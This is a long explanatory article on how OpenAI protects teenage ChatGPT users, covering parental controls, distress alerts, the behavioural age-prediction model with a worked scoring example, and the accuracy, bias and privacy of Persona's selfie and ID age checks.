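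The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17. Its chief executive, Arthur C. Evans Jr, called for "a more protective approach for younger users" and for adults to supervise young people's use of AI thoroughly. OpenAI's model was built only to estimate whether a user was under 18, so age prediction alone could not make ChatGPT more careful with a 13-year-old than with a 17-year-old. OpenAI also did not explain in September how it would identify children under 13, who are not supposed to use ChatGPT. Under the plan, an 11-year-old who went undetected would at most get the settings meant for teenagers.

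OpenAI said the principles describe "intended model behavior". ChatGPT can be judged against them, but their publication is not evidence that it meets them.

### Parental controls

Until age prediction was ready, OpenAI told parents to rely on parental controls, which it launched on 29 September 2025. The company had consulted Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Earlier that month, the attorneys general had told OpenAI that its safeguards had failed. In OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called the controls "a good starting point" but only part of the solution.

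Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and the controls begin once the other accepts. The content limits then apply to the teenager's account automatically, and only the parent can switch them off. The parent can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and can disable voice mode, image generation, memory or the use of the teenager's chats to train OpenAI's models. Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations, according to the company's current help page.

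The memory and training switches partly addressed Fairplay's complaint about data, but parents had to decide whether to use them. The sample settings page that OpenAI published with the launch showed both switched on, so a parent who linked the accounts and changed nothing else might well have left them on.

The distress alerts were the most consequential new feature, and the closest to what the Raines had asked a court to order. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers examines what it finds. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms. It was still working out when to call the emergency services if it believed a life was in immediate danger and could not reach a parent.

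The Raines had wanted an alert whenever a minor expressed suicidal thoughts. OpenAI set a higher threshold, which spares families some needless alarm but leaves more to its software and reviewers. The alerts also require linked accounts. Altman had written that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of any under-18 user with suicidal thoughts, but the company would ordinarily have no way of knowing who an unlinked user's parents were. Age prediction can put such a teenager under the content limits, but it does not give OpenAI a way to contact the parents.

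Linking accounts requires the teenager's cooperation. A teenager can decline the invitation, or accept it and unlink later. OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager unlinks. The procedure doesn't prevent a teenager from opening a second account without the parent's knowledge. OpenAI conceded that determined users could get around its content limits, and advised parents to talk to their children about using AI.

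The Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, tested the controls with a simulated teenager's account in November 2025. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the institute found weaknesses in age assurance, delays before settings took effect, exposure to risky content, and purchases made within the chat. The delays are a particular problem for quiet hours, since a parent who sets them at bedtime expects them to work that night. The test covered the original controls, which OpenAI changed in August 2026.

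### The rollout began before the January announcement

OpenAI announced age prediction on 20 January 2026, but the model was already in use by then. The company's own descriptions changed over the autumn:

| Date | How OpenAI described the model |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | "Building toward" a long-term system |
| 29 September 2025 | Building it "over the coming months" |
| 6 November 2025 | Still "building toward" it |
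| 11 December 2025 | In the "early stages" of rollout |
| 18 December 2025 | In the early stages of rollout on consumer plans |
| 20 January 2026 | "Rolling out" on consumer plans |

In December, OpenAI published *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on its new GPT-5.2 models. The same day, it said that it had started testing age estimation in some countries, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company was still working on identifying teenagers without misidentifying adults. The model therefore reached its first users less than three months after Altman's post and at least forty days before the announcement usually treated as its launch. If OpenAI's November wording was accurate, testing probably began between 6 November and 11 December.

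The safety report also shows that OpenAI had reason to hurry. In internal tests, GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster of the new models, refused fewer requests for sexualized text than its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that this made no material difference to users it knew to be minors, because their existing safeguards "appear to be working well". For everyone else, it added a separate layer of safeguards in ChatGPT, which its tests suggested helped to "mitigate the issue". A teenager who had given a false birth date would remain in this second group unless the new age-prediction model classified them as under 18.

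## How the age-prediction model works

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has described in general terms what information the model uses, but has published very little about how the model turns it into a prediction. In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI named four signals: how long an account has existed, the times of day when its user is usually active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. It introduced the list with "including", so there may be others.

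By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's help page also mentioned the general topics a user talks about. A company can record login times and account age without examining any messages, but its software has to process conversations to identify their topics. "Usage patterns" may have covered topics from the start, or OpenAI may have added them later, since it said in January that running the model would help it learn which signals improve accuracy. OpenAI has not explained which happened, and someone who read only the January post could reasonably have thought that the model did not use what they wrote.

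Users who say they are under 18 get teen settings whatever the model predicts, so the model is mostly useful for accounts whose users say they are adults. OpenAI confirms that a prediction can override the birth date those users gave.

In neither text does OpenAI disclose:

- what type of model it uses, or whether a language model reads the chats
- how it knew the ages of the users whose accounts it trained the model on
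- the threshold above which it treats an account as under 18
- how accurate the model is for particular groups, such as 13-year-olds or people who write in Spanish
- whether it has tested the model for bias

Bias is a practical concern because some adults keep school hours or study school subjects. The model may mistake an adult retaking secondary-school exams, or a recent immigrant practising basic English, for a minor. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to find out whether the model flags such people more often than other adults. In its original plan in September 2025, the company warned that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age", but it did not say whose ages would be hardest to predict.

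### How companies generally build such a model

A model that sorts accounts into two groups is a *classifier*. OpenAI has confirmed some of its classifier's inputs and that the predictions change over time. The other steps described here are standard practice in machine learning, and OpenAI may do some of them differently.

Engineers start with *labelled* accounts, whose users' ages they know or think they know. A company in OpenAI's position has three obvious sources of labels. Self-declared birth dates are plentiful, but they are wrong for minors who lie about their age, whom the model is meant to find. They can still be useful if most teenagers tell the truth, because the model can learn how honest fifteen-year-olds behave and then recognize dishonest ones who behave the same way. Accounts linked to a parent's give more trustworthy labels for teenagers, although families who link accounts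 may not be typical. Persona's age checks also give reliable labels, but mostly for adults whom the model has wrongly flagged as minors.

The engineers then turn each account's history into numbers, called *features*. One feature might be the share of messages sent between three and six on weekday afternoons, and another the number of days since the account was opened. A drop in use during the school holidays could be very informative, if the account has a long enough history. OpenAI has described its signals only in broad terms, so outsiders don't know which features it calculates from them.

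During training, software adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The simplest version, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. More complex models can learn from combinations of features, for example that homework questions indicate age differently when they stop in July than when they continue all year. The engineers then test the model on labelled accounts they kept out of training and use the results to choose the threshold.

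The model rescores accounts as new activity arrives. OpenAI confirms that someone who has used the adult version of ChatGPT for months can be moved to ChatGPT for Teens after an updated prediction. Rescoring lets the model correct early mistakes. It can also detect when a child has taken over an adult's account, which *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes as an advantage of this kind of system in general.

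Each time the model rescores an account, it can make a new error. Suppose an adult has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged each month, and that the months are independent. Over a year, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. The true figure would be lower because adults with unusual habits tend to keep them, so the months would not be independent. An operator can reduce the problem by requiring several high scores in a row before it moves an account. OpenAI has not said how often it rescores accounts or whether it takes such a precaution.

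OpenAI has promised to refine the model "continuously", but it will learn about some mistakes more easily than others. When a wrongly flagged adult verifies their age, the company learns of the mistake and can train the model to avoid similar ones. Minors whom the model misses seldom complain, so the company finds out about only a few, when a parent links an account that the model had classed as an adult's. Unless OpenAI looks for missed minors, for instance by studying a sample of families who agree to take part, its corrections will tend to make the model better at recognizing adults than at finding teenagers.

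### A worked example: the pupil and the tutor

The arithmetic behind a score is easiest to follow in *log-odds*. The odds that an account belongs to a minor are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. If one in ten accounts belongs to a minor, the odds for an account picked at random are 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*: how common that evidence is among minors, divided by how common it is among adults. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

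log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + ln(likelihood ratio)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one in ten accounts whose users claim to be adults belongs to a minor. That is the *prior*, the estimate before the model uses any data on behaviour. Suppose also that heavy late-afternoon use is twice as common among minors as among adults, frequent homework topics are six times as common, and accounts less than a month old are one and a half times as common.

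| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds | Log-odds so far | Probability of a minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | −2.20 | 10% |
| Late-afternoon use | 2 | +0.69 | −1.50 | 18% |
| Homework topics | 6 | +1.79 | +0.29 | 57% |
| New account | 1.5 | +0.41 | +0.69 | 67% |

A fifteen-year-old who signed up in September and does algebra with ChatGPT after school would score 67%. A forty-year-old tutor who signed up in the same month and uses ChatGPT to prepare algebra lessons at the same time of day would also score 67%, because the model has the same three facts about both of them. A 60% threshold would wrongly flag the tutor as under 18, while a 70% threshold would miss the fifteen-year-old.

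To tell tutors and pupils apart, the model needs evidence that differs between them. Tutors often ask for exercises with an answer key, which pupils seldom do. If that request is ten times as common among adults, its likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the tutor's estimated probability of being under 18 falls to 17%. But the model can use this clue only if it examines what she asks for, which reveals much more about her than the general topic of her chats.

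The result also depends heavily on the prior. If only one in twenty of these accounts belonged to a minor, the same evidence would give 49% instead of 67%. The score also changes with the evidence available. If the pupil had signed up in July, with no homework and no school timetable, the new account would be the only evidence, and the score would be 14%.

Adding the logarithms in this way assumes that the clues are independent within each group, which they probably aren't. Pupils and tutors both tend to work on algebra homework in the late afternoon, so the hour adds little once the topic has been counted. If late-afternoon use were only 1.1 times as common among minors who ask about homework as among adults who do, the final probability would be 52%. A well-trained model allows for such overlaps, but one that simply adds up separate clues will be overconfident.

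### Research on inferring age from conversations

Large language models have made it much easier to guess people's ages from their writing. Researchers had long trained specialized software to profile authors, but according to *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users try to guard against such guesses, the newer models are more accurate and can be used on a large scale. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes how an operator adds instructions before and after a person's text and asks the model to fill in attributes such as age, location and gender. The operator only has to improve the instructions and doesn't need to retrain the model.

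People reveal more to a chatbot than they realize. *Beyond PII* found that software that removes names and cities from a text gives little protection against indirect clues. Someone who never mentions their age may still mention a driving lesson, a curfew or a form tutor. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research showing that such leaks can accumulate over repeated interactions, and a regular ChatGPT user may have hundreds of conversations on record. OpenAI has the technical means to estimate age from these clues, but it hasn't disclosed whether it does so or uses a simpler tool that only labels topics.

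The study closest to OpenAI's task, *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), tested whether models could tell from a conversation alone that the speaker was under 18. It used 8,328 artificial dialogues in Chinese. About half were based on anonymized posts by people seeking psychological help, and the rest on school textbooks and adult courses and examinations. The researchers made the adults hard to tell from minors by including university students, candidates for professional exams and young adults with troubles much like a teenager's. Speakers stated their stage of life in the training dialogues but never in the 1,665 test dialogues.

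The researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the question directly. Then they put the model in a framework that made it quote the lines supporting its conclusion and check whom each clue was about. A mention of an exam doesn't suggest that the speaker is under 18 if the speaker's daughter is taking it, or if the speaker is remembering their own schooldays. The framework also supplied similar cases from the training set for comparison. The researchers also tested two specialized models: a Chinese language model trained on the labelled dialogues, and Aegis-Guard, a safety model adapted to the task.

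| Method | Share of minors found | Share of flagged speakers who were minors |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese language model | 64% | 67% |
| Aegis-Guard | 53% | 90% |
| Gemini, asked directly | 88% | 83% |
| Gemini with the framework | 90% | 94% |

These results are impressive for a small model that had only the text. But half the speakers in the test were minors, which makes the last column look better than it would on a real service. With the framework, the model wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. At the same rates, if 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the model would flag 90 of the minors and 56 adults. Nearly four in ten of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

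A cautious service would flag even more people as under 18. Zhang and colleagues' system classed speakers as adults when the evidence was insufficient, but OpenAI says it treats users as under 18 when it is unsure.

The researchers also asked 50 adults aged 20 to 30 to judge 40 of the test dialogues, most of them chosen to be difficult. These readers were right 72.6% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 83.4% on the easy dialogues but only 54.8%, barely better than chance, on five that the researchers classed as boundary cases. The readers split 25 to 25 on two dialogues. Some conversations may contain too little evidence of the speaker's age, though a model might use clues that people overlook.

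Artificial dialogues are a serious limitation but hard to avoid. Few people would publish their private chats along with their age, and *Beyond PII* notes a shortage of real-world data for this kind of research. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not establish how the method would perform on a real platform. Real users also write short messages about subjects like spreadsheets and recipes, and many of their conversations contain no clue to their age. However, OpenAI can combine months of conversations with login times and account age, which the researchers' models did not have.

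### Why 18 is a difficult line

Signals such as homework and school hours indicate that someone is at school, which helps distinguish a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old. They are a poor guide to whether someone is 17 or 18, because many pupils turn 18 before they finish school and some students start university at 17. Turning 18 changes a person's legal status but hardly changes their behaviour, so more data of the same kind, even a pupil's whole timetable, would not solve this problem.

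Lueks and colleagues similarly write that behavioural data will often fail to distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, citing Australia's government-backed trial of age-assurance technology. They found no clear data on how effective age inference is, and they rate the assurance it provides as low. They add that some experts consider it more useful for deciding who needs a more precise check.

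Zhang and colleagues' test cannot fill this gap. In the half based on courses and exams, they labeled each dialogue by curriculum stage, so one about a school subject counted as a minor's. This is a sensible way to label thousands of artificial conversations, but it means that this half tests whether a model can recognize a school pupil. It remains unknown how the model would treat an 18-year-old in the final year of school.

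Errors near the age-18 cutoff are also less serious than errors far from it. A 13-year-old who gets the adult version faces more risk than a 17-year-old who gets it a few months early, and a 40-year-old placed under teen settings has more to complain about than an 18-year-old. A single accuracy figure for all minors would hide this difference. A model that identified nine in ten minors could be missing mostly 17-year-olds, or a good number of 13-year-olds as well, and figures for each year of age would show which.

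Models that estimate age from speech can be wrong even about people whose age is far from the cutoff. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave three language models recordings of children under 13. Depending on the model and the test, between 2.5% and 42.5% of the responses estimated the child's age as above 13. Every model that answered estimated that some children aged 5 to 11 were over 18.

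OpenAI has not listed voices among its signals, so these error rates do not apply to ChatGPT's age prediction. But two problems that Stewart and colleagues found could affect any system that relies on a general-purpose model. The models sometimes estimated that the speaker in the same recording was under 13 one time and over 18 another. And during the study, a provider replaced one of the models with a successor that refused almost every question about age. A similar update could disable a company's age check if it relied on such a model. Stewart and colleagues therefore recommend testing a company's whole system, because results for one model may not hold for the system.

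Behavioural signals cannot establish a user's age on first contact. For this reason, *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, concludes that they can serve as a backup but are less suitable as the main check. Lueks and colleagues point out that this limitation may encourage people to open a series of accounts and abandon each one before the system has learnt enough to estimate their age. OpenAI's default to teen settings would prevent this if the company applied it to every new account, though it has a commercial reason not to.

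Rescorla and colleagues draw a distinction that favours OpenAI's approach. A gambling site has to keep minors out from their first visit, whereas a chatbot that only changes its settings can adjust them as it collects more information about a user. Minors also have less reason to evade such settings, provided the settings don't spoil the service for them. Teen settings may make no noticeable difference to a teenager who wants help with chemistry, but they obviously do to one who wants sexual role play.

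### What other companies say they do

OpenAI was following an established practice. Biometric Update grouped its model with the one YouTube already used. YouTube said in a blog post that its system estimates age from what people search for, the categories of video they have watched and the age of the account, regardless of the birthday they gave. CBS News reported that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, uses similar signals. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) adds that the company's software searches whole profiles for signs of children under 13, such as birthday celebrations or mentions of a school grade, and in some countries also looks at photos and videos.

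Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, announced its age-prediction system in October 2025 after several lawsuits over harm to children. It also said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, Fortune (2025) reported. The system uses signals that include information from third parties, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Anthropic requires Claude users to be 18 or over and looks for those who reveal in conversation that they are younger.

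| Company | Signals it names | What happens to accounts it judges too young |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Account age, hours and patterns of use, stated age, general topics | Moves them to ChatGPT for Teens |
| YouTube | Searches, categories of video watched, account age | Blocks age-restricted videos, stops personalized ads, turns on bedtime reminders |
| Meta | Content the user interacts with, profile information, account creation date; for under-13s, also text and images | Puts suspected teenagers in Teen Accounts; deactivates those of suspected under-13s, who must prove their age |
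| Character.AI | Login information, activity on the platform, third-party signals | Ends open-ended chats with characters |
| Anthropic | Users' own statements about their age; age information from app stores in some US states | Reviews flagged accounts and disables those it confirms as minors'; blocks app users whom the store lists as under 18 |

The companies have access to different evidence. Meta can read a friend's birthday message, while YouTube can see whether someone watches cartoons. OpenAI has no network of friends to examine, but ChatGPT's users describe their lives in detail. Anthropic's method started with the most direct evidence, a user's own admission, and will miss any minor who is careful not to reveal their age. In its post on user wellbeing, Anthropic said it was developing a second classifier for "more subtle conversational signs", which would bring its method closer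 to OpenAI's. It updated its privacy policy in June 2026, and since July some Claude users may have to verify their age through Yoti, according to SQ Magazine.

The consequences differ even more than the signals. An adult whom YouTube mistakes for a minor loses access to some videos, but one whom Anthropic mistakes for a minor could lose the whole account, so Anthropic has good reason to review cases before it acts. Anthropic also relies on app stores, according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. Some US states now require these stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to developers. Anthropic then doesn't have to estimate ages on those phones, but it depends on the store having the right age.

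There is little public data on how well these systems work. Meta reports that its technology has placed millions of Instagram accounts in four countries into Teen Accounts. That shows the system is used on a large scale, but nobody can judge its accuracy without knowing how many of those users were teenagers and how many teenagers it missed.

The chat platform Discord differs from OpenAI in two ways. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says that its model uses account age, saved payment methods, the types of servers a user has joined and general activity, but not the content of messages. Discord also assigns users to an age group only when the model is highly confident, and asks everyone else to confirm their age. When OpenAI is in doubt, it applies teen settings, which an adult can accept or challenge.

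### Profiling everyone to find the minors

The model is meant to identify minors, but most of the people whose habits it analyses are probably adults. Adults it classifies correctly have no reason to notice, because their accounts don't change.

Lueks and colleagues give several reasons to object to this. Age inference works better with more data, so it gives companies an excuse to collect more and keep it longer. It encourages them to push people into opening accounts. And it gets the public used to the idea that surveillance is acceptable if the purpose is good. In an Australian survey they cite, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks online activity to guess age. Adults and teenagers both rated it the least acceptable method of age assurance.

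The survey asked about tracking online activity in general, and people may object less when a service analyses only how they use that service. Lueks and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that people felt so strongly, since platforms routinely profile their users for advertising. But people also have a reason to object more when the service is ChatGPT. Altman has argued that they confide in it as they would in a doctor or a lawyer, and a list of the topics someone discusses with a doctor is sensitive even if nobody reads the notes.

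The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that it spares most adults a direct age check. Checking everyone would mean sending hundreds of millions of faces or identity documents to Persona. Prediction mostly uses information OpenAI already has, so the added intrusion comes more from analyzing data than from collecting it. For adults the model classifies correctly, this is probably a smaller loss of privacy than submitting a passport scan.

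Besides a universal ID check, OpenAI could leave the content of messages out of the model, as Discord says it does. In the worked example, homework was the strongest clue, and without it the pupil's score would drop from 67% to 25%. The tutor's score would drop too, so the model would miss more minors but wrongly flag fewer adults like her. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a separate step that first decides whether a request justifies estimating age at all, because a system that does so too readily profiles people unnecessarily. A chatbot built on that principle might estimate a user's age when they ask for violent role play, but not when they ask for a soup recipe. Zhang and colleagues also advise against using the estimate on its own to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and want uncertain cases to have access to human review and an appeal.

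OpenAI says it will no longer run age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age with Persona. Where verification is available, an adult who dislikes the profiling can therefore stop it by supplying a selfie or an ID. But prediction is supposed to spare people that check, and someone who objects to both does not have this option.

According to the same help page, the option to verify does not appear in the age settings of accounts that OpenAI has already identified as belonging to adults. This wording implies that adults whom the model has classified correctly, who should be the great majority, cannot use those settings to opt out of age prediction. They can email objections to OpenAI, but OpenAI does not promise that an objection will stop the predictions.

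## How a wrongly flagged adult proves their age through Persona

### From the email to the result

The forty-year-old algebra tutor in the worked example would learn from an email and a prompt in ChatGPT that the model had flagged her as under 18. Her account would stay active with teen settings on, and she could leave it that way unless she lived somewhere that requires an age check. To get the adult version back, she would open Settings, select Account and then Age, and see which age group ChatGPT had put her in. She would then have to choose "Verify age", which leads to Persona, because she couldn't correct her birth date there.

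According to OpenAI's help page on age prediction, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both, depending on the country. The tutor takes the selfie with her phone or webcam. If Persona also requires an ID, she uploads a photo of it, and Persona reads the birth date and compares her selfie with the ID photo. Persona then sends OpenAI the result, along with her date of birth or an estimate of her age. If she passes, ChatGPT removes the teen settings, though this can take a short time.

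In January 2026, OpenAI promised that wrongly flagged adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access with a selfie. By the autumn, a selfie was not enough in some countries, including Italy. Adults could verify at any time if an updated prediction had moved them out of the adult version. Everyone else had to check whether "Verify age" appeared in their settings, because not every account was eligible. A bug in the phone apps showed the option to people who couldn't use it, so OpenAI advised them to sign in through a web browser and see whether Persona opened.

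Some adults will fail the check. Someone who cancels halfway can try again, but after too many unsuccessful attempts ChatGPT directs the user to support, according to OpenAI's help page on required checks. OpenAI doesn't give the limit on that page. The teen settings may stay on in the meantime.

Italian adults may have to prove their age twice. If they miss the deadline for the compulsory check and OpenAI deactivates their account, they can recover it through Stripe, a payments company that also verifies identity. The Stripe check restores access but doesn't change the age group ChatGPT assigned them. An adult who also wants the teen settings removed must then verify their age through Persona.

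People who have just turned 18 may also need Persona. OpenAI was still introducing an automatic move to the adult version in the autumn of 2026, and it says in *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* that users who don't have the automatic move yet can verify their age instead.

### How software estimates age from a face

Persona's software first checks the picture's lighting and sharpness and the size of the face, and prompts the user to move or find better light if necessary. It then sends the picture to Persona's servers, where a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns from many example images, estimates the person's age in years. Persona compares the estimate with its customer's rules, which determine whether the user is accepted, rejected or asked for more evidence.

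Persona says the network was trained on more than a million images that Persona and its technology partner collected with consent, and that the company never trains it on selfies from its customers' users. The partner is Paravision, whose age-estimation technology Persona entered in an Australian government trial in 2025.

Biometric Update criticized OpenAI for advertising the check as fast and simple without using plain terms such as "biometrics" or "facial recognition". "Biometrics" would be fair, but "facial recognition" fits only when Persona compares a selfie with an ID photo.

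Developers usually report accuracy as *mean absolute error*, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines as the average difference between estimated and actual age:

mean absolute error = (sum of |estimated age − actual age|) ÷ number of people

Mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and actual age, doesn't show how often a system makes serious mistakes. If software estimates three 20-year-olds as 20, 20 and 26, its mean absolute error is two years, the same as if it had estimated 18, 22 and 22. Persona's system made a serious mistake in the Australian trial when it estimated that a 15-year-old Indigenous participant was 62.

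Persona advertises an error of under two years. Paravision reports an average of 1.56 years in the Australian trial, the lowest of any company, with the next lowest at 1.66. But on Persona's largest benchmark, of about 200,000 images, the error was 2.30 years for people aged 18 to 24 and 3.63 years for those aged 25 to 70. The Australian images were mostly of teenagers and young adults, whose ages are easier to estimate closely, so the advertised figure makes the system look somewhat more accurate than it is. The larger error for older adults matters little here, because a 45-year-old estimated to be 41 still passes.

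### Why a selfie often fails people aged 18 to 20

The most useful independent evidence on Persona is the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025). The testers sent the system images of people whose ages they knew and counted how many it estimated as 18 or over:

| Actual age | Images | Estimated as 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 72 | 10% |
| 16 | 135 | 34% |
| 17 | 167 | 53% |
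| 18 | 360 | 74% |
| 19 | 353 | 63% |
| 20 | 204 | 75% |
| 21 | 48 | 96% |
| 25 or over | 121 | 100% |

The tutor has little to worry about. A 19-year-old student would have failed more than a third of the time, while about half of the 17-year-olds would have passed. Oddly, 19-year-olds did worse than 18-year-olds, probably by chance in the sample.

The testers deliberately left out a *buffer*, a margin that services add to the legal age to keep minors from passing. With a three-year buffer, a user would have to look at least 21 to pass on a selfie alone. The testers concluded that Persona's system needs a buffer of at least two to three years to work reliably, and Persona recommends 2.5 to 3 years.

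In Persona's own figures, requiring an estimated age of at least 25 rejected everyone under 18, but also about 98% of those aged 18 to 20. With a margin that large, nearly everyone in that age group would still need an ID check after the selfie.

OpenAI's behavioural model is also least reliable around 18, so the adults it is most likely to flag wrongly have the least chance of correcting the mistake with a selfie. OpenAI's help pages don't give the minimum estimated age needed to pass the selfie check, so an 18-year-old can't know in advance whether a selfie is likely to work.

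The selfie can also undo a correct prediction. If the model flags a 17-year-old and Persona then estimates that he is 19, he gets the adult version of ChatGPT. OpenAI stops running age prediction on verified accounts, so the model would not flag him again. The error would matter for less than a year, until he turns 18, but for a 15-year-old it could last almost three years. Without a buffer, Persona's system passed one in ten 15-year-olds.

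### NIST's tests

NIST runs a continuing evaluation that any developer can enter. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested age-estimation programs on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. In the edition updated to August 2025, the mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photos ranged from 2.2 years for the best program to 5.9 years for the worst.

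Hanaoka and colleagues also tested a policy called Challenge-25, which accepts anyone who appears to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for further proof. On the same photos, the best program wrongly accepted 1.9% of 17-year-olds, while the worst accepted 52%. Raising the required age to 28 cut the lowest rate to 0.5%. The choice of supplier therefore matters at least as much as how far above 18 the required age is set.

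Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's results of 15 May 2026, a program from the Germany-based developer Dermalog had the lowest error rate for Challenge-25, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. Average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were falling among the newest programs.

None of this measures ChatGPT's check directly. Persona lists NIST among the organizations that have evaluated its technology but gives no NIST result. Neither Persona nor Paravision appears among the developers in the August 2025 edition. NIST tests several kinds of face software, so Persona may be referring to a different evaluation. For now, the Australian figures are a better guide to how ChatGPT users will fare.

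NIST's tests show why two selfies of the same person can produce different results. Programs generally did worse on border officers' webcam photos, which had lower contrast and more turned heads. A selfie taken on a laptop in a dim bedroom has similar problems. Glasses increased the error of four of the first six programs that NIST tested. Persona's system avoids this problem by not estimating the age of anyone wearing glasses, as the Australian testers confirmed, so some users will have to take theirs off.

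### Differences by sex and skin tone

Many programs overestimate teenage girls' ages more often than boys'. In NIST's August 2025 results, the newest program from Yoti, the firm OpenAI used before Persona, judged 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or over, compared with 0.8% of boys. A few programs did the reverse. Results also varied by place of birth. A program from Innovatrics judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be at least 25, but none of the 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe.

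Persona's benchmark shows only a small gap between the sexes. Among people aged 18 to 24, the mean absolute error was 2.38 years for women and 2.23 for men. The differences were larger when Persona also divided people by race, with errors ranging from 1.90 years for Black women to 2.86 for South Asian men. These averages don't show whether the software overestimated or underestimated people's ages, and only an underestimate would hurt a wrongly flagged adult.

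NIST doesn't sort its results by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues consider it technically problematic to work out someone's skin tone from a photograph, and use region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. The Australian testers did attempt it, with a classifier based on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). These were Persona's results when users had to appear at least 18:

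| Skin type | Images | Adults estimated as under 18 | Minors estimated as 18 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 989 | 28% | 14% |
| III–IV | 1,027 | 24% | 17% |
| V–VI | 206 | 10% | 23% |

The system tended to give higher age estimates for people with darker skin. Persona says this bias favoured them in some cases, and it did help adults trying to leave the teen settings. But it also made dark-skinned minors more likely to pass as adults and lose the protection of those settings. The percentages for people with the darkest skin are the least certain because that group was the smallest.

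### Checking an ID, and adults who have none

A government ID can settle whether someone close to 18 is an adult, because it gives an exact birth date. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that NIST's Patrick Grother told a conference in 2024 that age estimation was potentially as effective as checking the birth date on an ID. That may be true across a whole population with a generous buffer around the age limit, but it doesn't help a 19-year-old whom the software takes for 17.

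Software generally matches a selfie with an ID photo by turning each face into a set of numbers and measuring how similar the two sets are. If the similarity score is high enough, it accepts the faces as the same person's. Persona told the Australian trial that it can also check documents against national databases and read the chip in a passport. On its help page, OpenAI mentions only the birth date and the face match.

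The ID must be valid and legible, and show the user's full name, date of birth and a clear photo of their face. Accepted documents vary by country, but commonly include passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and work permits. A birth certificate won't work because it has no photo, and neither will an expired passport. Users may cover their ID numbers before they upload the picture.

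These rules exclude some people who are clearly adults. In a country without national identity cards, someone who neither drives nor travels abroad may have no acceptable document, and refugees may have lost their papers.

An adult whose computer has no camera can use another device. OpenAI allows people who cannot take a selfie to use an ID instead. Without a selfie, Persona has no live face to compare with the ID photo, so the check gives weaker evidence that the ID belongs to the user. It is unclear how this would work in Italy if Persona asks for both a selfie and an ID.

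OpenAI publishes no figures on how many adults cannot complete the check. According to Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Persona*, the company usually starts with a selfie and asks for a document only if the estimated age is close to the limit or the picture is poor. Suppose that one 18-year-old in ten has no accepted ID, and that having one is unrelated to looking young. Without a buffer above the age limit, 26% of 18-year-olds would fail the selfie, and about 2.6% would have no way to prove their age. With a three-year buffer, nearly all of them would need an ID, so the share unable to prove their age would rise towards 10%.

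As a result, ChatGPT keeps treating most of these adults as teenagers, but those in Italy could lose access to their accounts.

### What happens to the selfie and the ID

OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes them within seven days of verification. OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an estimated age, which it stores under its own privacy policy without the seven-day limit. So a user who supplies an ID may replace an invented birth date in OpenAI's records with a real one.

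Persona's general policies are little help in checking these promises, because its terms vary by customer, according to its *FAQ* for Reddit users. Persona told Malwarebytes that customers control how it handles and deletes data (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). OpenAI's instructions to Persona, which are not public, therefore determine what happens to a ChatGPT user's passport photo.

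Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told a security researcher by email in February 2026 that Persona lets customers keep data for up to three years and that OpenAI's limit was one year. He also wrote that Persona schedules data from age checks for deletion as soon as the check is complete. This is compatible with OpenAI's seven days if deletion takes a little while. The one-year limit would then apply to other identity checks that Persona does for OpenAI.

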